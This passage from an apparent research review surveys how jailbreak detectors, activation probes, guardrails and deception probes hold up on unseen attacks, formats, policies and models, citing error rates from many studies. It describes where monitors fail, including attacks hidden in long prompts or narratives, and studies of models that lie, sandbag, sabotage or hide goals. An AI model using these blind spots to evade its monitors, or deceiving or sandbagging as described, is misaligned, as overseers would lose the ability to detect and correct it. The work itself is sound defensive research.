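An operator can also withhold data by date, training a monitor on early data and testing it on later data. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, did this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. They trained their detector, a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters, on the first month. Its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

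Retraining every week solved most of the problem, even without new human labels. The detector labelled each week's prompts itself and added them to its training data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, recall over the whole period was 99.7%, the same as with human labels, compared with 95.8% for a detector trained only once. The method needs enough labelled data at the start. With one week of labelled data instead of a month, self-labelling did slightly worse at a 1% false positive rate than not retraining (97.5% against 98.0%).

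The jailbreaks change slowly partly because of how Piet and colleagues built the dataset. They made about 3,000 of them by combining just 76 templates with different harmful requests, sampling the templates day by day according to their popularity on a website, so many of the later attacks reuse a template from an earlier month. On two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from the dataset, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers.

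A second system did better on those, catching 51% and 79%. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system replaces the original question with other harmful ones and checks whether the model answers those too, rather than learning what attacks look like. It missed more of the familiar jailbreaks than the retrained detector did, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts to new threats.

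No fixed dataset can reproduce the way real attackers adapt to the monitor they face. Fomin responds that developers need to test with both withheld datasets and adaptive attacks, because the first measures performance on unfamiliar data and the second measures resistance to someone trying to evade the monitor.

### What a single withheld factor leaves open

A drop in one of these tests rarely has a single possible cause, because withholding one thing usually makes several others new as well.

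| Study | What the researchers withheld | What else could be new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fomin | One dataset | Attack, topic, format, authors, definition of harm |
| Akhi | Three attack types | Documents and wording |
| Kirch and colleagues | One attack method | The format that the method imposes |
| Qiu and Li | All datasets but one | Attack, topic, format, definition of harm |
| Piet and colleagues | Later months | The mix of attacks and of harmless requests |

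The probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of InjecAgent's attacks. The conversations in InjecAgent include tool definitions and tool output, the requests concern tasks such as shopping and email, and the attacks come from one research project. The probe may have failed because of the format, the topic, the attack or a pairing of them. Adding harmless conversations with the same tools to the training data would expose the probe to the format but not the attacks. If recall then rose, the format was at least part of the problem. If it stayed at zero, the developer would have to vary the topic or the attack next.

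A poor score on a withheld attack type also doesn't predict a large combination gap. Akhi's classifier missed most encoded attacks when it had trained on none. If it had trained on encoded attacks in several topics, it might have caught them in a new topic, like monitor B in the earlier invented example.

Kirch and colleagues' data could be used to test monitors directly on unseen combinations, because it pairs each of 35 attack methods with each of 300 requests. Grouping the requests by topic would give each combination of method and topic enough examples for a combination holdout with a matched control. Testing a monitor that flags attacks would also require harmless requests for every combination.

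## Monitors tested across domains, formats and monitored models

Developers who write their own test data instead of pooling public datasets can vary the domain, the format and the monitored model separately. Google DeepMind has come closest to this for a monitor in actual use. Kramár and colleagues trained activation probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google used the findings when it deployed probes on Gemini.

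### The Gemini probes as a grid

The nine test datasets fill eight of the twelve cells in a grid of prompt structure and content. The probes were also tested on every cell marked "trained".

| | Attacks | Jailbroken attacks | Hard negatives | Ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short** | Trained | Tested only (two datasets) | Trained | Trained |
| **Multi-turn** | Trained | Missing | Trained | Missing |
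| **Long** | Tested only | Missing | Missing | Tested only |

Hard negatives are harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The multi-turn attacks start innocently and become malicious over several messages. For the long prompts, the researchers placed a short request before, after or among whole code repositories. The ordinary long prompts average over 900,000 tokens. The researchers built one jailbreak dataset by applying known tricks to the short attacks. For the other, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro hide each attack in a narrative.

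Every cell marked "tested only" contains either long prompts or jailbreaks, both absent from training, so these cells are level holdouts. Ordinary multi-turn traffic would be a true combination holdout, because the probes were trained on multi-turn conversations and on ordinary traffic, but never on the two together. All the multi-turn conversations in training concern cybersecurity, and many are attacks, so a probe could treat a series of messages as a sign of harm. Nothing in the grid would reveal this, although ordinary multi-turn conversations presumably make up much of what a chatbot handles.

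The table gives error rates for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted monitor.

| Error (%) | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Attention probe, long prompts in training | Windowed probe | Prompted Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attacks missed* | | | | | |
| Short | 13.7 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Multi-turn | 63.3 | 35.9 | 29.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Long | 99.1 | 87.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
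| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Narrative jailbreaks | 47.6 | 43.4 | 35.5 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | | | |
| Short hard negatives | 11.4 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 8.2 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| Short ordinary traffic | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Long ordinary traffic | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The averaging probe weights every token equally, so a 45-token attack in a 900,000-token prompt contributes 1/20,000 of the score, too little to stand out from the surrounding code. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but one trained without long prompts still missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts.

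Using the highest token score instead creates the opposite problem, because 900,000 harmless tokens offer many chances for a stray high score. One such probe caught every long attack but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. As a compromise, the windowed probe computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

The two attention probes are nearly a matched comparison. With long prompts in training, the share of long attacks missed fell by almost 87 percentage points, while the share of short attacks missed barely changed. Clearly, this kind of probe can learn to detect long attacks. But long-prompt training cost 22 times as much, so Kramár and colleagues looked for a design that didn't need it. The windowed probe's 3.0% is a good result, but they designed the probe to handle long prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle a change nobody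 had anticipated.

Novelty does not reliably predict which cells have the most errors. The windowed probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, which were in its training data, but only 2.4% of known jailbreaks, which were not. Prompted Gemini also did worse on the multi-turn attacks than on the short ones, so the probe's misses are probably due in part to the difficulty of those attacks. The jailbreak tricks may even have made attacks easier for the windowed probe to detect, since it missed more of the plain attacks.

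Small differences in the table mean little. The error rates on multi-turn hard negatives are all multiples of 1/61, so that dataset apparently has 61 conversations, and the difference between 3.3% and 11.5% comes from five conversations.

### A new question about familiar data

Developers can apply a prompted monitor to a new domain by changing only the question it answers. Martin and Roger fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 models to answer a question about each conversation with 1 or 0. In one experiment, they trained a monitor only on conversations from a dataset about cyber harm. They then gave it transcripts of AI agents doing coding tasks and asked whether the agent had done anything dangerous that the user hadn't requested.

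Training on cyber harm produced 75% of the improvement that training directly on agent transcripts did. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the untrained model had an AUC of .80 and direct training raised it to .96, cyber training would raise it to .92. Adding cyber data to a small set of agent transcripts also helped, even when there was 14 times as much cyber data as transcript data.

The same kind of training failed in two other situations, which Martin and Roger call overflowing and sticking.

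| | Cyber-harm conversations | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| **The cyber-harm question** | Trained | Overflowing: the monitor also flags chemical harm and misinformation |
| **A new question** | Sticking: asked whether the user is French, the monitor still flags cyber harm | Agent transcripts: 75% of the possible improvement |

Sticking, the earlier failure with the question about French users, is a failure on a pairing of prompt and data, because the model could answer that question correctly before fine-tuning. Training used only one question, so its wording never helped predict the answer, and training did not reinforce the model's use of it.

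Surprisingly, the monitor did better when both the question and the data were new. Martin and Roger attribute this to agent transcripts looking too different from the training conversations to trigger the old rule. But the old rule may also have helped, because a monitor that flags anything harmful will often be right about dangerous agents. Asking the monitor whether the user in the agent transcripts is French would help separate these explanations.

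A strict combination holdout would also need the French question in training. The developer could ask both questions about film reviews and only the cyber question about cyber conversations during training, then ask the French question about cyber conversations at test time.

The researchers largely fixed both problems by training the model on general instructions after the classification training, which slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. The order mattered because their 3,000 classification examples contributed one token each, while 200,000 instruction examples contributed about 800 million tokens in total. When they shuffled the two together, the instruction data overwhelmed the classification data. Training on classification first preserved most of the benefit, and so did giving each classification token 125 times the weight.

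Format changes caused much less trouble. Paraphrasing the question or asking for "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0 made no difference. Training against prompt injections in the user's messages also made the monitor more robust to injections in an AI's messages, though how much depended on the learning rate.

### Policies absent from training

Companies also use guardrails, which are monitors that read a written policy along with each request. *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) compared five guardrails with the general-purpose models they were built from. One test used a common safety policy of the kind guardrails are trained on, and another used a financial services policy with categories such as impartiality and misconduct. The table shows F1 scores.

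| Guardrail | Familiar policy: guardrail | Familiar policy: base model | Financial policy: guardrail | Financial policy: base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | .73 | .72 | .58 | .54 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | .77 | .83 | .65 | .81 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | .84 | .82 | .65 | .81 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | .84 | .84 | .70 | .80 |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | .85 | .83 | .83 | .86 |

On the financial policy, four of the five guardrails did worse than their base models. Each guardrail was tested on the same requests as its base model, so the proportion of harmful requests can't explain the difference. The larger Llama Guard caught only 55% of the violations, while its base model caught 83%. A stricter threshold doesn't explain that gap either, because about 80% of the flags were correct for both models.

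Liu and colleagues suspect that guardrails memorise the policy they train on, much as Martin and Roger's monitor kept answering its old question. They therefore vary the policy, either by deleting one to five categories at random or by rewriting it to forbid a request it used to allow. The same request then appears with different policies and different correct answers, so the model has to use the policy to answer correctly.

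With this training, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored .83 on the financial policy, compared with .71 after ordinary fine-tuning. Repeating the original examples to match the larger amount of data gave .67, so the amount of data didn't cause the improvement. Rewriting policies without deleting categories taught the model to flag everything, because the rewrites only turned allowed requests into forbidden ones.

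The benefit was smaller for a Gemma model with two billion parameters. It scored .80 with varied policies and .75 with ordinary fine-tuning, but .81 with no fine-tuning. The Llama figures need some caution because two of them imply different shares of violations among the financial test cases. The precision reported for the untrained model implies at most 39%, while the result for the model that flagged everything implies 50%.

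### Deception probes with a shared template

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe to detect signs of lying in a small Qwen model, using its answers about geography, and tested the probe on science and history. Repeating this with each of the other two subjects as the training set gave six train-test pairs, all with an AUC of 1.0.

All the lies came from one role-play template, which began by proposing a fiction game, while all the honest answers followed short, direct questions. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe could have scored perfectly by recognising the template. The test varied the subject, but the format alone predicted the label in every cell, so the probe did not have to learn anything about lying.

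*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) shows that a probe can depend almost entirely on format. The probes were meant to detect whether a model was facing a test or a real user, not to flag harm. Ordinary probes misclassified over 94% of real-use prompts as tests when the prompts were written in benchmark format. Probes trained on paired data, in which format no longer predicted the answer, learned the intended distinction.

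Matched cases can reveal the same weakness in domains the probe has trained on. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) compared attacks with "clean twins", matching conversations without the attack. In familiar applications, the median AUC across six monitored models fell from .99 on the standard test to .87 against the twins. Adding matched harmless cases to training raised it to .98. The study also used a level holdout, withholding two of four applications at a time, such as travel booking and office work. Without the twins, a developer might attribute errors to a new application when they also occur in the familiar ones.

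A probe may also detect that an agent is under attack without detecting whether the agent then acts unsafely. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) tested these two abilities separately. A simple probe on a Qwen model distinguished attacked cases from the rest perfectly, but its AUC was only .63 for identifying unsafe actions among the attacked cases. Another probe in the study reached .85 on the second task.

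### From role-play to other kinds of deception

Transfer is much weaker when the kind of deception changes. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play lies by Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other datasets. Two are about insider trading and one is about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

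| Test | AUC, trained on role-play | AUC, trained on the test's own kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirmation | .874 | About .94 |
| Insider trading, report | .706 | About .94 |
| Sandbagging | .606 | .869 |

The right-hand column shows that the activations contain most of the information needed. The role-play probe missed much of it because it learned a direction that separates honesty from deception in role-play but not in the other cases.

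Yoo and Skapars looked for a better direction among the 100 principal components along which the role-play activations vary most. A probe trained only on role-play, but restricted to between 8 and 15 of these components, reached an AUC of .93 on the insider-trading report and .83 on sandbagging. Choosing the components required labelled examples from the new setting, which a developer wouldn't have for an unforeseen kind of deception.

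They also tried a method that needs no such examples. A language model read the role-play texts at both ends of each component, described the contrast between them and rated how likely it was to carry over. Keeping the 19 top-rated components gave .88 on the insider-trading report but only .66 on sandbagging.

The direction of transfer also matters. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with lies it told because the scenario gave it an incentive.

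| Trained on | AUC on instructed lies | AUC on spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.000 | .918 |
| Spontaneous lies | .999 | .981 |

An explicit instruction to lie gives a probe an easy shortcut. A probe trained on spontaneous lies can't use it, because those cases contain no such instruction and the honest answers came from scenarios with similar incentives. Luikham suggests other explanations, including that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces in the activations and that the training labels are noisier. The .918 figure is also favourable, since it comes from the best-performing combination of token positions.

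The probes transferred worse when they had to classify the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed lies correctly identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but 99.5% of honest answers. It labelled most lies as honest. An operator would see few false alarms and might think the probe was working well.

### More varied training data

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a much broader training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. They made about three-quarters of the transcripts by adding a follow-up question to material from an existing dataset, such as whether the model answered accurately. Whether the model's reply is honest or a lie depends on what came before it.

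| First answer | Reply: "Yes, I answered accurately" | Reply: "No, I didn't" |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Honest | Lie |
| **False** | Lie | Honest |

If the four cells are equally common, neither the first answer nor the reply predicts the label by itself. A model that only added up their separate effects would do no better than chance, so the probe has to learn the interaction. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for transcript length and the number of messages.

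Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task, in two collections of simulated environments. The best probe AUCs were .987 and .980, slightly above the .977 and .976 of the best text monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. At a 1% false positive rate, one probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a text monitor did. They set each monitor's threshold using the harmless steps in the test itself, so these figures don't include any loss from applying a threshold to new data.

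This improvement over the role-play probe can't be confidently attributed to the variety of the training data, because the studies also used different models and tests. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that performance kept rising up to the full training set, but their smaller samples drew equally from all 28 families, so the experiment varied the amount of data but not its variety. Separating the two effects would require removing whole families while keeping the number of transcripts fixed.

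Changing the follow-up question also shifted the AUC by up to .33 for a Qwen model with two billion parameters, but by at most .06 for models with nine billion or more. The researchers used a more specific question for the second collection because vaguer ones caused false alarms in its long episodes. In deployment, the question would have to be chosen before anyone knew what the agent might do.

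One experiment shows how a probe's result can depend on a single line of the prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. When the prompt identified an enterprise customer, a probe separated these false denials from true ones with an AUC of .997. When it identified a free user, the AUC was .75, and the probe caught 2% of the false denials at a 2% false positive rate. They suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the hidden goal when it talks to free users. In that case the probe is working correctly, but an auditor who tested only the free-user prompt would miss the hidden goal.

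### The monitored model as a factor

For an activation probe, "monitored model" can mean either the model that wrote the text or the model whose activations the probe reads. These are usually the same model, but a developer can separate them by running one model's transcript through another.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that handled everyday tasks such as email and shopping under pressure to mislead the user. They replayed the agents' transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. The probe for false claims had an AUC of .979 on transcripts from Google's Gemini models.

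| False positive rate per turn | False claims caught (of 37) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 (100%) |

The probe ranked the transcripts well, but many deceptive ones scored close to the highest-scoring honest ones, so its recall depended heavily on the threshold. The false positive rate is measured per turn and recall per transcript, and transcripts average 16 turns. More than 2% of honest transcripts could therefore contain a false alarm, but if the AUC of .979 is also measured per transcript, it limits that share to about 5% at that threshold.

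Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the probe on the same model's activations, although a different model wrote the text it read, so this result doesn't show that a probe can move between models. They also didn't test a probe on Gemini's own activations, so we don't know how much performance is lost by using a stand-in. The method is useful when a company doesn't give outsiders access to a model's internals, but it can only detect deception that leaves some trace in the transcript.

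A probe on a model's activations can detect lies that aren't apparent from the transcript. In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, and only one was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts looked alike, yet a probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of .995. The probes were trained mostly on replayed text, since even the Qwen model that contributed most to the training set wrote only 3% of it.

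Moving a trained probe from one model to another is harder, because different models have activations of different sizes with no shared meaning for each number. *Rift* uses relative representations to get around this. Nyoma ran the same 48 neutral prompts, called anchors, through every model and described each new activation h by its similarity to the anchors:

code(h) = (cos(h, a<sub>1</sub>), …, cos(h, a<sub>48</sub>))

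Here a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>48</sub> are that model's own activations for the anchors, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Each code has 48 numbers whose meanings are comparable across models, so a single probe can be used on all the models.

This also let Nyoma vary the format of the lies, which the earlier test across subjects had not done. A second template asked the model to bluff in a game. The average AUC was .873 with a new template and the same family of models, .933 with a new family and the same template, and .821 with both new. If the AUC with nothing new was close to 1.0, the two separate losses nearly add up to the joint loss, so there is little sign of an interaction. However, both templates told the model to deceive, so the probe may have detected the instruction.

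Prompt length also affected transfer between models. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match the length of the lying ones, probes still transferred between the Qwen and SmolLM2 models, with AUCs of .87 to .90. But the AUC for transfer from Qwen to Microsoft's Phi-3 fell from .96 to nearly zero, so the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. The padding affected Phi-3 unusually strongly, so it isn't clear whether the original result depended on length or the padding itself caused the failure.

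*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to safety monitoring, among other tasks. Its probes predict whether a separate safety classifier would call a model's answer unsafe. The study tests transfer to a new dataset within one model, and to a new dataset and a new model together. The second test comes close to crossing domain with monitored model, but it withholds both the dataset and the model from training. A combination holdout would train one probe on several models and domains and leave out only one pairing, such as fraud on Model C. Relative representations make this possible because the probe can learn from all the models at once.

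Operators more often face a smaller change, an update to a model they already monitor. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines whether a probe stays reliable after such an update without retraining. Retraining is often feasible, though. Most labels in the FIBS data depend only on the transcript's content, so a developer can replay the same transcripts through the updated model and fit a new probe to its activations.
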